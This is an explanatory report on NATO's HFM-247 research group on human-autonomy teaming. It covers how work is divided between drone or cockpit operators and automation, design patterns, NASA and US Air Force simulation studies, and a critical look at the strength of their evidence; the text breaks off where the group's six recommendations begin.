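# NATO's HFM-247 research task group on human-autonomy teaming

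## What was HFM-247, and who took part?

HFM-247 was a NATO research group that worked from 2014 until about the end of 2017. It studied how military operators and autonomous systems, especially drones, can act as a team and change how they divide the work during a mission. This subject is usually called human-autonomy teaming, in which people and autonomous systems work interdependently toward a shared goal and communicate with each other. Mark Draper of the US Air Force Research Laboratory chaired the group.

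### A NATO research task group

NATO members coordinate defence research through the alliance's Science and Technology Organization (STO). The STO replaced the Research and Technology Organisation (RTO) in 2012, so reports from that period carry either RTO or STO in their numbers. Panels of national experts run the programme. The Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel covers the health and performance of military personnel and how they use their equipment. It numbers all its activities in one series, which includes HFM-217, a workshop, and HFM-247, a research task group.

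A research task group is a fixed-term team of scientists from several countries that have agreed to work on a problem. Each country pays for its own research, and NATO supplies the framework for meetings and publishes the results. The chair so has little power to commission an experiment, and what the group can study depends largely on what national laboratories are willing to fund. In HFM-247, the experimental work came from "technical activities", the national research projects that member countries contributed.

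HFM-247's recommendations were advisory, and no air force had to change a control station because of them. NATO doctrine and standards go through separate procedures that require governments to agree.

### Supervision, autonomy and teaming

Suppose one operator has four drones searching the roads ahead of a convoy. The operator cannot fly all four by hand, so he or she uses supervisory control, which means setting tasks for automated systems, monitoring them and intervening when needed. Controlling a drone involves several nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the next takes it along a route, and the outermost deals with what the mission requires. A supervisor works mostly in the outermost loop and leaves motion control and routine navigation to the automation, but still has to monitor the health of every aircraft across all the loops. Published estimates from 2007 of how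 many vehicles one operator could supervise ranged from four or five to twelve.

A system's level of autonomy is how much of a task it may decide or do without asking a person. Suppose one of the drones meets bad weather and needs a new route. At a low level of autonomy, the software displays several possible routes and the operator picks one. At a higher level, it picks a route and waits for approval, or gives the operator a short time to veto the choice. At a still higher level, it changes course and reports afterwards. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out a ten-step scale in 1978, running from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. Such scales are still used. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) combined levels of automation with design patterns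 for teams in *Designing by Degree*, to give designers a shared language.

A level of automation fixed in advance will suit some moments of a mission and not others. If the convoy comes under fire, the operator may want to hand the whole road search to the software and concentrate on one camera. Automation is adaptable if the operator makes that change, and adaptive if the system makes it, perhaps because the operator has left three alerts unanswered. Adaptable automation requires an operator who is already overloaded to make a decision about workload. Adaptive automation removes that decision but can leave operators unsure which tasks are still theirs, which may be worse than being busy.

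Teaming adds two-way communication between the operator and the software. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Shively's (2017) progress briefing to HFM-247, described automation that communicates with operators in a more human way, in terms of goals, and shows them the reasoning behind its recommendations and actions. In the convoy example, the software would recommend the western route and explain that the eastern one would leave the drone short of fuel. The operator might answer that the convoy has turned and the western road no longer matters, and the software would plan again around the new goal. Operators still supervise the automation in this version of teaming, but Shively expected its openness to let them trust it only when trust was appropriate, and so target their supervision better.

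Definitions of the field are somewhat stricter. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) defines an autonomous agent as one that has a degree of self-government, takes on its own role or set of tasks, and works interdependently with human team members. An autopilot that holds a set altitude would hardly qualify. The four drones might, depending on whether their software can act on the information that the convoy has turned.

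### Where the group came from

The idea of a machine as a crew member is older than the drones. Between 1988 and 1997, a series of workshops on the "Human-Electronic Crew", begun jointly by the German, British and American air forces, dealt with pilots and the software that might assist them in the cockpit. The 1988 meeting was subtitled *Can They Work Together?* and the 1994 one *Can We Trust the Team?*, and both questions would have suited HFM-247's agenda twenty years later. But a cockpit assistant helps a pilot who is flying one aircraft, whereas the later groups had to deal with a person on the ground responsible for several.

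NATO's work on that newer problem began with the task group HFM-078 (also known as TG-017 or RTG-017), which reviewed the human factors issues of uninhabited military vehicles across many possible applications. Its successor, HFM-170, built demonstrations. According to Draper and van Breda's (2012) *Introduction* to the HFM-170 report, this programme followed directly from the earlier review and looked for methods of supervisory control and interface designs that would let a single operator control multiple vehicles. The panel also held a workshop in Prague on 8–10 May 2012, whose proceedings were published as NATO STO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012). The name of the next task group, two years later, no longer mentioned supervision.

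The change came partly because supervision gets harder as operators take on more vehicles and the vehicles become more autonomous. Each added vehicle needs watching, and people are poor at watching reliable equipment for hours in case it fails. More autonomy lowers the workload in quiet periods, but it can also leave the operator with a poor understanding of the situation when they have to step in. A better display helps only so far if the division of labour stays fixed. This is a reason to allow tasks to be reassigned between operator and machine as the work goes on, which requires both to keep track of who has which task and why.

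The other part has to do with the machines. When software can plan a search or revise a route, there are decisions to negotiate, which there aren't with an autopilot. That makes it more reasonable to treat the software as something like a partner.

HFM-247 took up human-autonomy teaming early. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that researchers were still only "beginning to transition" from studying human-automation interaction to studying human-autonomy teaming. The group therefore had no settled body of findings to apply, which probably explains much of how it worked.

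### Dates and members

The group first met in Paris on 28–30 April 2014, but sources differ on when it ended. NATO's list of activities gives December 2017, while the evaluation report on NATO's 2018 symposium on human-autonomy teaming gives the group's dates as 2014–2018. Most likely, the official mandate ended in December 2017 and the evaluator also counted the work around the symposium, though neither document confirms this. The December date fits the progress Shively reported when the group met in Pittsburgh on 2 May 2017, the only meeting from its later years with an easily found public record. One simulation was finished, two were in progress and a piece of software was due that October.

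According to the executive summary of the final report, 20 scientists from seven NATO nations took part. Only a few can be tied to the group by name:

- Mark Draper, the chair, worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. He had also co-written the introduction to the HFM-170 report, so the move from supervision to teaming took place partly under the same people.
- Jay Shively, of NASA's Ames Research Center in California, presented the American civil aviation work to the group.
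- Axel Schulte came from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which trains German officers and has a long record of research on cockpit assistants.

The symposium's evaluator also names a member from Sweden, which does not fit the summary's description because Sweden joined NATO only in 2024 and was a partner country throughout the group's life. Partner countries can take part in STO research. The summary may have left partners out of its count, in which case the group had at least 21 members from eight countries. Or it may have included Sweden among the seven and used "NATO nations" loosely. Neither explanation can be confirmed without a full list of members, so the safest figure is "about 20".

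### How the group worked

According to the executive summary, the group began by listing research challenges in human-autonomy teaming. It then reviewed research on human teams, and each nation contributed at least one technical activity. There were ten activities in all, so some nations must have contributed more than one. Alongside them, the group worked on design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of a recurring design problem and a solution to it. Finally, the group revised its list of challenges based on what it had learned.

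The study of drones started with a review of human teams because psychologists already knew a lot about what makes those teams succeed. In a well-known 2005 synthesis, Eduardo Salas, Dana Sims and Shawn Burke identified five components of teamwork: leadership, monitoring one another's performance, backing one another up, adaptability, and putting the team's goals ahead of one's own. For these to work, members also need a shared understanding of the task, mutual trust, and communication in which the receiver confirms that a message has arrived and the sender checks that it was understood.

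Much of this translates readily into requirements for a machine. To back up the operator of the four drones, the software needs to estimate how busy the operator is and which task is slipping. To share an understanding of the mission, it needs to represent the goal as well as the route, or it will keep searching a road that no longer matters. Confirmed communication means that a handover of the search is complete only when the receiving side has acknowledged it. Shively's briefing shows the same borrowing from human teams in its emphasis on goal-directed communication and visible reasoning. Because the summary gives no more detailed account, the briefing is the best available indication of what the group borrowed.

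The comparison between human-machine teams and human teams may not fully hold. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack qualities that human teams depend on, including humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that designers would do better to build machines that complement people than to imitate teammates. In military teams, human crew members can answer for a mistake but a drone's software cannot, so the operator has to keep an authority over the machine that they might not need over a colleague. Research on human teams can still help designers, but each principle they borrow from it is a hypothesis until someone tests it with a machine in the team. O'Neill and colleagues found 76 empirical articles that met their criteria, but still judged that far less was known about success in human-machine teams than in human ones.

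Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the model of human teamwork applies to working with machines. *Special Issue on Human-Autonomy Teaming in Military Contexts* (Schulte, 2021), an editorial Schulte wrote with a colleague from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an online experiment by Joseph Lyons and Kevin Wynne. Participants read a short description of a new technology with either strong or weak teaming characteristics, then rated it on six qualities: agency, benevolence, communication, interdependence, synchrony and team orientation. The scales reliably measured perceptions of the technology as a teammate. But the participants were judging a written description, and an operator's view of a machine could well change after an hour of working with it.

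NASA's project is an example of how national work fitted into the group's programme. Shively outlined its four goals in Pittsburgh. The NASA team first built a conceptual model of teaming and then tested the ideas in simulations. It had presented its patterns for solutions at a 2016 conference on human-computer interaction, and was still developing a reusable software agent that other systems could adopt. The group's common framework was still being developed when the first national experiments ran, so experience from the simulators could inform the patterns.

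### The final report

The group set out its results in technical report STO-TR-HFM-247, which covers the challenges, the review of human teams, the national activities and the design patterns, and ends with six recommendations. The report's publication date is unconfirmed, and the end dates given for the group don't settle it because task groups often publish after they stop meeting. According to the Pittsburgh briefing, two of NASA's simulations were unfinished in May 2017 and its software agent was not due until October, so a complete account of the national work is unlikely to have been ready before the last months of that year.

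## How did the group propose to divide and adjust work between people and machines?

According to the executive summary of its final report, HFM-247 started from the problem that a teaming solution built for one application rarely transfers to another. For example, a method for handing fuel management from a pilot to software might also be useful for drones, but drone designers are unlikely to find it if it is described in terms of valves and pumps. The group therefore tried to describe solutions as design patterns that were general enough to apply to other systems.

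The idea of design patterns comes from architecture. In the 1970s Christopher Alexander and his colleagues catalogued recurring problems in buildings and towns, gave the core of a solution to each, and linked the entries so that a designer could start with a large pattern and work down to smaller ones. Software engineers adopted the idea, which became popular through a 1995 catalogue by Erich Gamma and three colleagues. Each of its entries has a name, a problem, a solution and the consequences of using it, including the bad ones. NASA's members of HFM-247 hoped patterns would help with human-autonomy teaming as they had with software. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* (Shively, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) points out that reusing a proven pattern helps developers avoid problems that otherwise show up only late in implementation, and gives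 them common names for what they are building. But the group had fewer examples to draw on than Gamma and his colleagues, who could take their patterns from many working programs, because in 2015 there were few human-autonomy teams outside simulators.

### The elements of a pattern

The method came from within the group. Axel Schulte presented his approach to the group in 2015, and Mark Neerincx of TNO and Douglas Lange of the US Navy gave a presentation on patterns the same year. Shively and his NASA colleagues credit all three. The nomenclature appeared in print in 2016, midway through the group's work, so the final report may use a revised version.

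A designer starts with the *work objective*, the overall purpose of the work. For an airline flight, this is to get the passengers safely to their destination. The objective sets off a *work process*, whose inputs are information (such as a clearance from air traffic control), supplies (fuel) and the physical environment (weather). The process acts on a *work object*, here the passengers, who end up in another city. Work processes also connect in hierarchies and networks. The airline's dispatch office is above the flight in a hierarchy because it sets the flight's objective and receives reports on its progress. Air traffic control is beside the flight in a network because controllers and crew exchange requests and clearances while pursuing their own objectives.

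The designer decides who or what does the work only after this. The *work system* has two roles. A *worker* understands the objective, pursues it on their own initiative and breaks it down into tasks. *Tools* carry out tasks when the worker tells them to. Every work system needs a human worker, because tools alone have no purpose. Schulte's scheme puts the operator inside the system boundary, whereas conventional systems engineering usually treats the operator as a user outside it. The engineer therefore has to design the division of work as part of the system.

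A cognitive agent can take either role. As a tool, it is in a *hierarchical* relationship with the human, who gives it tasks. As part of the worker, it is in a *heterarchical* relationship, closer to that of a colleague, and acts towards the objective without waiting for instructions. This gives three top-level patterns:

- In delegation, the pilot tells an agent to manage the fuel, and the agent operates the pumps and valves. The pattern also covers an operator who directs several agents with a drone each, or a team of agents that coordinate among themselves.
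- In an associate system, the agent follows the flight alongside the pilot. It may draw attention to a warning the pilot has missed, or take on a task when it estimates that the pilot is overloaded.
- In a hybrid, the pilot delegates work to one agent while a second agent helps the pilot to manage it.

Delegation lets one person cover more ground, while associate systems are mainly a remedy for the mistakes people make when they supervise automation.

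The nomenclature cannot represent an agent that commands a human, and an agent in the worker's role may not set or question the work objective. These rules build user sovereignty into the notation, the principle that the human user keeps the authority to direct and overrule the system. The ban on questioning seems too strict by the standards of a human crew, since airlines have spent decades training first officers to challenge their captains. However, the agent may still dispute the route, which is a means to the objective.

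### One pilot in the cockpit

NASA was studying airliners that would carry one pilot on domestic flights and two on long-haul flights, where one would often be asleep. In this concept, the pilot on board is the captain. Onboard automation does much of what a second pilot does now, such as entering data into the flight management system and helping with checklists. A dispatcher on the ground, responsible for many aircraft, takes on some of the planning with the help of more automation.

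Shively and colleagues built their pattern by walking through a fuel leak on a flight from San Francisco to Boston:

1. The onboard automation detects a fuel imbalance and alerts the pilot and the dispatcher. At this stage a simple sensor would do, so it counts as a tool.
2. The pilot asks for a diagnosis. The automation, now drawn as a cognitive agent, reports a leak in the left tank.
3. The pilot tells the agent to manage the fuel. It opens the cross-feed valve and turns off the right-hand pumps, so that the engines draw fuel from the left.
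4. The pilot tells the dispatcher that the flight needs to divert. The dispatcher delegates the planning to an agent on the ground and sends the resulting flight plan to the aircraft.
5. The pilot checks the plan and agrees to it, then asks the onboard agent to arrange the diversion with air traffic control. The agent reports that the controllers have approved it, and the pilot tells it to go ahead.

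The pilot controls the goal throughout. The agent manages the fuel system and talks to the controllers, but the pilot decides whether to divert and gives the order to do so. The agent reports its diagnosis and the controllers' answer, but much less about the fuel. Shively and colleagues put its fuel management at level nine of Sheridan's scale, where the agent informs the pilot only if necessary.

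In their second scenario, a thunderstorm lies across the route to Chicago. The dispatcher sends up a new flight plan, but air traffic control rejects it and requires a six-minute delay. The onboard agent offers the pilot two ways to absorb the delay. Slowing down would save fuel but give the storm longer to grow or move, while holding beyond the storm would burn more fuel but carry less risk of another detour. The pilot chooses to hold and negotiates with the controllers directly. In the fuel leak scenario, the agent negotiated, so this task can move between pilot and agent with little change to the overall pattern. Shively and colleagues were not surprised that the pattern fitted both cases, because NASA's operating concept had already fixed most of the roles. For the same reason, the fit is weak evidence that the pattern would transfer to a different kind of system.

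Most of NASA's concept is about giving work to automation, but it adds a ground pilot when the workload rises beyond what the pilot on board and a busy dispatcher can manage, as in an engine fire or a loss of cabin pressure. The ground pilot has remote access to the controls and no other aircraft to look after, and takes command if the pilot on board is incapacitated.

In the third scenario, an agent supervises a human, which the nomenclature does not allow. On the final approach to Washington, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The agent calculates the point of no return and warns the pilot that it will lock the controls. When the pilot does nothing, it locks them, alerts the dispatcher and corrects the course. Only one link in the diagram changes. Shively and colleagues concluded that authority, which their patterns had only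 implied, might have to become an explicit element. They assumed that the dispatcher could give control back to the pilot, so a human still had final authority, but it was the dispatcher rather than the pilot.

### Changing the division during a mission

In *Tech Activity Update*, Shively (2017) presented the group with NASA's conceptual model, which puts a teaming agent between the operator's interface and the rest of the automation. The agent polls the automation for risks and alerts the operator to them. The operator can ask it why it recommends something, what would happen if circumstances changed, or how one option compares with another. It answers with alternatives, predicted outcomes, its reasoning and its level of confidence.

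*Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* (Shively, 2017), NASA's chapter for the group's summary report, names three tenets behind the model: two-way communication, transparency, and an interface that the operator directs. The operator directs it by calling "plays", a term from team sports. A play is a plan for reaching a goal that states what the automation and the operator will each do. Calling one reassigns several tasks at once, which is quicker than setting a level of autonomy for each, and the operator decides when to do so.

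Working agreements let the software reassign work too, under rules set beforehand. Lange's project, an American system called IMPACT, was meant to let a few people command several teams of uncrewed vehicles. When text in a chat stream indicates a job to be done, IMPACT's task manager creates a task and assigns it to a person, a software assistant or both. The users' working agreement determines how much authority the task manager has to do this, and users can change any assignment by hand. In the one-pilot cockpit, an agreement might let the agent balance fuel between the tanks without asking, as long as it reports each transfer, but require the pilot's approval for any change of destination.

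IMPACT's developers described working agreements in a template adapted from software engineering, with headings for intent, motivation, applicability, structure and participants, and human requirements and consequences. The motivations come from research on teams and human performance, whereas a software pattern might be motivated by the computing resources a task needs. A working agreement makes the software easier to predict and lets people contribute knowledge that the software's models lack. The developers expected greater trust and a shared understanding of how the work gets done.

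They used the same template for two other patterns. In "instructor and student", the user teaches the task manager to recognise new kinds of task. This takes effort, and if operators are too stressed to teach, the software will not learn to help them. "Ultimate override" sets aside any working agreement and gives the person full control without negotiation. It suits situations where a human is legally responsible or the software's models are known to be inadequate. The developers thought an override might make people more willing to use the automation, but might also lead them to trust it too little. They based these expectations on earlier research and planned to test them.

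The British approach combined adaptable autonomy with policy management, which uses standing rules to define what the software may do and in what conditions. British researchers had developed a similar arrangement around 2000 in the Cognitive Cockpit, a project on computer assistance for military pilots. Its scheme, Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, gave each task a setting on a range from full pilot command to full automation. At intermediate settings, the computer might advise only on request, offer advice unprompted, or act unless the pilot revoked its permission. Pilots could choose the settings before take-off, change them in flight, or agree to rules for changing them automatically.

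A policy or working agreement makes the choice between adaptable and adaptive automation easier. The system can change the division of work when the pilot is busy, on terms the pilot accepted earlier, when there was time to think. The pilot stays in charge by setting the terms and being able to withdraw them. The weakness is that someone has to foresee the situation, and pilots may most need help in situations that no rule covers.

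Dialogue management covers when and how the agent and the operator communicate. Shively's model includes rules of etiquette that depend on context, such as time pressure, since a pilot fighting an engine fire doesn't want to hear about a slightly better cruising altitude. Dialogue management also covers disagreement. NASA's flight planner ranks airports for a diversion by factors such as weather, runway length, distance and facilities. In the version with teaming features, the operator can reweight these factors, perhaps to favour a closer airport when a passenger is ill, and see a new ranking. In the cockpit version, the pilot can also propose a different airport. These changes affect the terms of a delegated task but not who performs it, and the operator still accepts or rejects the result.

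Explicit communication of intent and transparency also inform decisions without reassigning tasks. If an agent announces that it is about to open the cross-feed, the pilot can stop it. If the pilot tells the agent that the aim is now to land quickly, the agent can stop looking for ways to save fuel. Transparency gives the operator grounds for a decision, including the information needed to tell when the software is wrong and overrule it. NASA's planner originally gave only a ranked list of airports, and the revised display added the reasoning and weights behind the ranking. Because pilots found some of the planner's numbers misleading, the designers replaced them with categories in plain English.

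### The objection from interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues objected to designing teams by allocating tasks. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they argued that methods for deciding who should do each task, or how autonomous the machine should be, overlook how team members depend on each other while they work. Even when one party performs a task alone, the other may need to know how it is going, or may be able to improve the result.

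When fuel leaks in NASA's scenario, the pilot hands fuel management to the agent, which opens the cross-feed. Whether that is wise depends on where the leak is. In 2001 the crew of an Air Transat airliner over the Atlantic mistook a leak at the right engine for an imbalance between the tanks. They opened the cross-feed, which sent more fuel to the leak. Both engines eventually stopped, and the aircraft glided to a landing in the Azores. An agent that relies on tank readings could make the same mistake, while a pilot might ask the cabin crew to look for fuel streaming from the wing. Recording that fuel management belongs to the agent would leave out this difference in what each can check.

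Johnson and colleagues proposed a method called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks the activity into tasks and lists the capacities each one requires, such as sensing, interpreting or deciding. Then the designer considers each team member as the performer, with the others in support. The performer may be able to do the task alone reliably, do it alone but imperfectly, or contribute only with help, or may be unable to do it at all. A supporter's help may be essential or may make the work more reliable or efficient, or the supporter may be unable to help. For diagnosing the leak, the agent would probably count as able but imperfect, and the pilot as able to make the diagnosis more reliable.

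Each such dependence becomes a requirement for the interface. Johnson and colleagues group these requirements under observability, predictability and directability. The pilot needs to see the readings behind the agent's diagnosis, anticipate what the agent will do next, and be able to tell it to treat the leak as an engine leak instead. Some dependence is unavoidable because neither party can do the task alone. A designer who thinks only about who does which task is likely to overlook the optional dependence, since the task appears to get done without it.

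Patterns answer part of this objection because they describe relationships as well as tasks, and the heterarchical link exists because some work is shared. But a line between pilot and agent does not show what each needs from the other. Shively and colleagues found that their cooperative link covered two different things. In one, two parties search together for the best airport. In the other, an agent lists options while a person prunes the list and supplies new constraints. When they went back over the fuel leak, they labelled the links to show whether they involved management, decision-making or cooperation, which helps, though the labels remain broad. The template used for IMPACT goes further by covering what a pattern requires of the human. A designer could reasonably choose a pattern first and then use interdependence analysis to work out the details, though this would take a good deal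 of work and many judgements about what each party can do.

HFM-247 concluded in its executive summary that the usefulness of patterns was still unproven. Members had been applying the method to their national projects to find out how general it was. At NASA, Shively and colleagues spent considerable time debating whether a piece of automation was an agent or a tool, and used existing scales of automation, situation awareness and crew skills to help them decide. Other teams might well draw the same cockpit differently, which is a problem for a notation meant to make designs comparable. In May 2017, Shively reported that the written description of NASA's pattern had gone through several months of drafts and comments. A convincing test would be whether designers in another field could use a finished pattern to build a better system than they would have built without it. Nearly a decade later,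 van Tuijn and colleagues still found it difficult to build coherent sets of team patterns, because designers had too little structured support.

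## What did the national projects show, and how strong is the evidence?

HFM-247 relied on its ten technical activities to test its ideas in practice. The traceable results come mostly from American simulators. They give some support to dividing work by role and to showing operators the software's reasoning. They provide much less evidence about the group's central idea, changing the division of work during a mission.

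### The projects that can be identified

NASA's work on airliners and dispatchers was one of the ten activities, and IMPACT, the American system for commanding teams of uncrewed vehicles, was almost certainly another. British members worked on policy management and on how to measure a team's effectiveness, though these may have been parts of a single activity. Germany must also have contributed at least one activity, since every nation did, and the most likely source is Axel Schulte's institute in Munich. The institute was then developing an associate system for helicopter crews who command drones from the cockpit. The system would first alert the crew to an urgent task, then simplify the task, and take it over only if those steps were not enough. About half of the ten activities can't be confidently matched to particular projects.

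The US Air Force Research Laboratory compared IMPACT with a simpler control station in an initial evaluation published in 2017, and the results favoured IMPACT. But IMPACT combined plays, route planning, a task manager and several other aids, so the comparison can show that the combination helps without showing which parts are responsible. A designer who wants to borrow one pattern needs that information.

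Joseph Mercado and colleagues' experiment for the IMPACT programme, published in 2016, is more useful in this respect because it varied only transparency. Thirty participants managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent. For each task, the agent offered two plans and recommended one, but its recommendation was sometimes wrong, so participants had to decide when to overrule it. At the lowest level of transparency, they saw only the plans. The next level added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added its predictions and how uncertain they were.

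Participants made better decisions as transparency increased. They were more likely to accept good recommendations and to reject bad ones, which is what trust calibration requires. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Neither their workload nor their response times went up, which is a little surprising because the fuller displays gave them more to read. However, choosing between two plans is a narrow task, and these results might not hold for an operator with several such choices waiting.

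### Expert judgements of military value

The group's final report also assesses the military relevance of five capabilities, one British and four American, to three missions: surveillance and reconnaissance, base protection, and troops in contact. The British capability appears to have combined adaptable autonomy with policy management, in which standing rules limit what the software may do.

These missions make quite different demands on a team. Surveillance can involve hours of uneventful watching, so the operator's attention is likely to be the weak point. In base protection, jobs come up unpredictably and often need the same vehicles. A drone might be inspecting a gap in the fence when a patrol reports a suspicious truck at the gate, and someone has to decide which job can wait. "Troops in contact" means soldiers on the ground are exchanging fire with an enemy. The operator supporting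 them has very little time, and a mistake about who is where could kill them.

A capability could therefore do well in one mission and badly in another. For example, a working agreement that lets software reassign a surveillance task without the operator's approval would save the operator an interruption, but it could be dangerous in a firefight if the software moved the camera away from the soldiers at the wrong moment.

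The usefulness ratings were expert judgements, and no one tested the five capabilities in trials of the three missions. Such judgements are a sensible way to decide what to study next, because experienced people can often tell when an idea will not work in a real operation, but they are much less reliable as predictions of performance. An expert who rates a task manager highly is probably imagining one that recognises tasks correctly and presents them clearly, both of which are difficult to achieve. A high rating is therefore best read as meaning that the capability would be worth having if it worked.

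### Supervisor or teammate

The most direct test of the move from supervision to teaming was an American experiment in 2019, after the group had finished. Mark Draper, HFM-247's chair, was one of the experiment's advisers. Twenty-four participants used a control station that let one operator manage several simulated vehicles defending a base. Each participant worked with a teammate, and a task-management interface helped the two coordinate.

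The experimenters varied the structure of the team, the complexity of the mission, and whether the teammate was a person or an autonomous system. In the operator-driven structure, which represented supervisory control, the operator directed the teammate's work. In the role-driven structure, which represented teaming, the division of work followed from each member's role. Mission complexity was either low or high, and every participant experienced all four combinations of structure and complexity in 30-minute trials. Some participants worked with a human teammate and the others with an autonomous one.

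Teams performed better on every measure with the role-driven structure, and workload was lower. Each participant tried both structures, so differences in skill between participants can't easily explain the result. This is good evidence that how a team divides its work matters, at least in a simulated base defence.

The experiment is weaker evidence for teaming in the full sense. An operator who directs a teammate has to do the work and also decide what to hand over and when. Clear roles remove much of that burden, and might have helped even if the operator and teammate had otherwise hardly behaved like a team. Each structure also stayed in place for a whole trial, so the experiment did not test what happens when a team switches structures mid-mission, which was what HFM-247 most wanted to understand.

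The experimenters found no difference in team performance between human and autonomous teammates, but they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either. If they split the participants evenly, each group had 12. A comparison of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large.

The human pairs communicated more, and participants rated human teammates higher for trust and reliability than the autonomous teammate. This lower trust may have been justified if the autonomous teammate made more mistakes than a person, but it was too low if the autonomous teammate did its tasks equally well. The number of messages is also hard to interpret, because a pair may talk a lot when it is coordinating well or when it is resolving confusion. The experimenters concluded that teaming could be beneficial but that interfaces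 had to provide transparency and support interaction between teammates.

Frost, Ruff and Behymer's *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* describes a task manager for teams with more than one operator. It summarised each task's priority, how recent it was, who had it and whether it was finished. The original design contained the information operators needed, but an evaluation found that the critical parts were not accessible enough, so important details of the vehicles' tasks had to move to the top level of the display. An interface can therefore be transparent, in that it contains all the relevant information, and still not give a busy operator the information they need.

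### NASA's dispatchers

In May 2017, Shively briefed the group in Pittsburgh on findings from one recent simulation. It was most probably the study reported in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2018), which Shively co-wrote and the team presented at a conference in July 2017.

Six participants acted as the dispatcher in NASA's one-pilot concept. When bad weather, a system failure or a medical emergency made a flight's route unsuitable, they used NASA's flight planner to find another. They did this both with the planner's teaming features on, which let them question it, and with those features off, when it mainly gave them a ranked list.

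Brandt and colleagues found that participants preferred the ground station with the teaming features to the plain version. Participants said its displays and automation were better for keeping up with operationally important issues, gave them enough situation awareness to do the task, and reduced their workload. They also generally agreed that the features supported teaming with the automation.

All of these findings are opinions from a very small group. If six people choose at random between two equally good stations, they will split five to one or wider, in either direction, about 22 per cent of the time. Even a unanimous preference would only show that participants liked the station, and they can usually tell which version the experimenters have been working on. Self-reported situation awareness is a particular problem because operators don't know what they have missed.

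Brandt and colleagues designed the study to demonstrate, evaluate and refine the proposed features, not to settle whether teaming works. They called it a part-task study, meaning that it reproduced only a portion of the dispatcher's job. Six knowledgeable users may be enough for that purpose, because they can find a confusing number or a missing option in an afternoon, and the designers can fix it before they run a larger experiment.

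The team drew more cautious conclusions when it looked beyond questionnaires. Shively (2017) reported that subjective and behavioural indicators together suggested both potential advantages and disadvantages of teaming. One likely disadvantage is slower decisions, since a dispatcher who examines the planner's reasons and changes its weights may take longer than one who accepts the first airport on the list. The extra time may be worthwhile, but only if the first airport is a poor choice.

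In a later NASA study, published in 2024, operators managed several small drones for wildfire work with and without an automated assistant. The researchers detected no significant differences in objective performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, although there were signs that participants preferred the station with the assistant. The task and software differed from those in the dispatcher study, but both results are reasons not to treat a preference for automation as evidence that it improves performance.

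### What to measure

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as success, a question British members of HFM-247 addressed in their work on team effectiveness. Research on human teams distinguishes effectiveness from performance. In the synthesis by Salas, Sims and Burke, performance concerns the outcome of a team's work, regardless of how the team achieved it, while effectiveness also includes how the members worked together.

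The distinction matters more when a team includes machines. Suppose a dispatcher accepts every route the planner suggests, and all the flights land safely. The outcome is excellent, but the dispatcher has added nothing and would probably not notice a bad suggestion. Another dispatcher might question the planner, catch an error and finish a little later. The first would score higher on speed, but the airline would be better off with the second when the planner was wrong.

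University researchers who worked with the NASA team on the dispatcher study argued for combining three kinds of measure: people's subjective responses, the behaviour of both operator and automation, and the performance of the operator, the automation and the whole system. They recorded workload during the scenarios, how long participants took to resolve a problem, and where they looked. The researchers tracked gaze to check whether participants used the teaming tools, since the planner's reasoning could not have helped someone who never looked at it.

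Each measure can mislead when used alone. A long look at a display may mean that it is useful or that it is confusing, and low workload may mean good support or an operator who has stopped paying attention. Measures of the whole system can also hide a transfer of work from one person to another, such as from the pilot to the dispatcher. For a group interested in changing the division of work, handovers are also worth measuring, including how long they take, how often both parties think the other has the task, and how quickly the operator can take it back. The American experiments provide little evidence on these points.

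### The 2018 symposium

HFM-247 supplied 11 of the 21 papers at HFM-300, a NATO symposium on human-autonomy teaming held in October 2018. The symposium was the widest public showing of the group's work, and a technical evaluation report assessed the papers.

The evaluation used a seven-point quality scale. Papers averaged 4.95 and ranged from 3.33 to 6.00. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the typical paper was rated fairly good, and at least one was rated below the midpoint.

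The raters were members of HFM-247. They knew the subject well, which was an advantage in a field with few specialists, but more than half of the papers came from their own group. Even if no one rated their own paper, raters may have been generous to colleagues of four years or shared the assumptions behind their work. Any such leniency would make the true average lower than 4.95. The individual scores are also likely to be imprecise. Three whole-number ratings that total ten would produce a mean of 3.33, so some papers may have had as few as three raters. If so, one rater changing a rating by one point would move a paper's score by a third of a point.

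The ratings measure the quality of the papers, so a paper could rate highly while describing an untested concept. The evaluator's written criticism is more informative about the evidence. The evaluator found more advocacy for human-autonomy teaming than hard evidence that it worked, and weak coverage of legal and ethical questions.

The first criticism fits the published record. The NASA study rests on the opinions of six people, and the military-relevance analysis on expert judgement. Mercado's transparency experiment and the base-defence experiment are partial exceptions, though the second appeared only after the symposium. A new field needs concepts before it can test them, which explains the shortage of evidence but does not make up for it. Advocates have reason to be more modest until those tests are done.

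The weak legal and ethical coverage is harder to excuse, because one of the group's missions was troops in contact. If a drone in that mission carries weapons, the law of armed conflict requires someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A team that reassigns tasks during a mission has to keep track of who is responsible for that judgement and whether they have the time and information to make it. In August 2018, two months before the symposium, governments in a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons had affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. The designer of a working agreement therefore has to list the tasks that the software may never take over, however busy the operator is.

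## What did later NATO work take from HFM-247?

Later NATO groups and their members worked on at least two of HFM-247's six recommendations, meaningful human control and team design patterns. They might have worked on both without HFM-247's recommendation. Campaigners against autonomous weapons were using the term "meaningful human control" before the group existed, and Dutch researchers were developing team design patterns while the group was at work.

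### The six recommendations

According to its executive summary, HFM-247 recommended further work in six areas:

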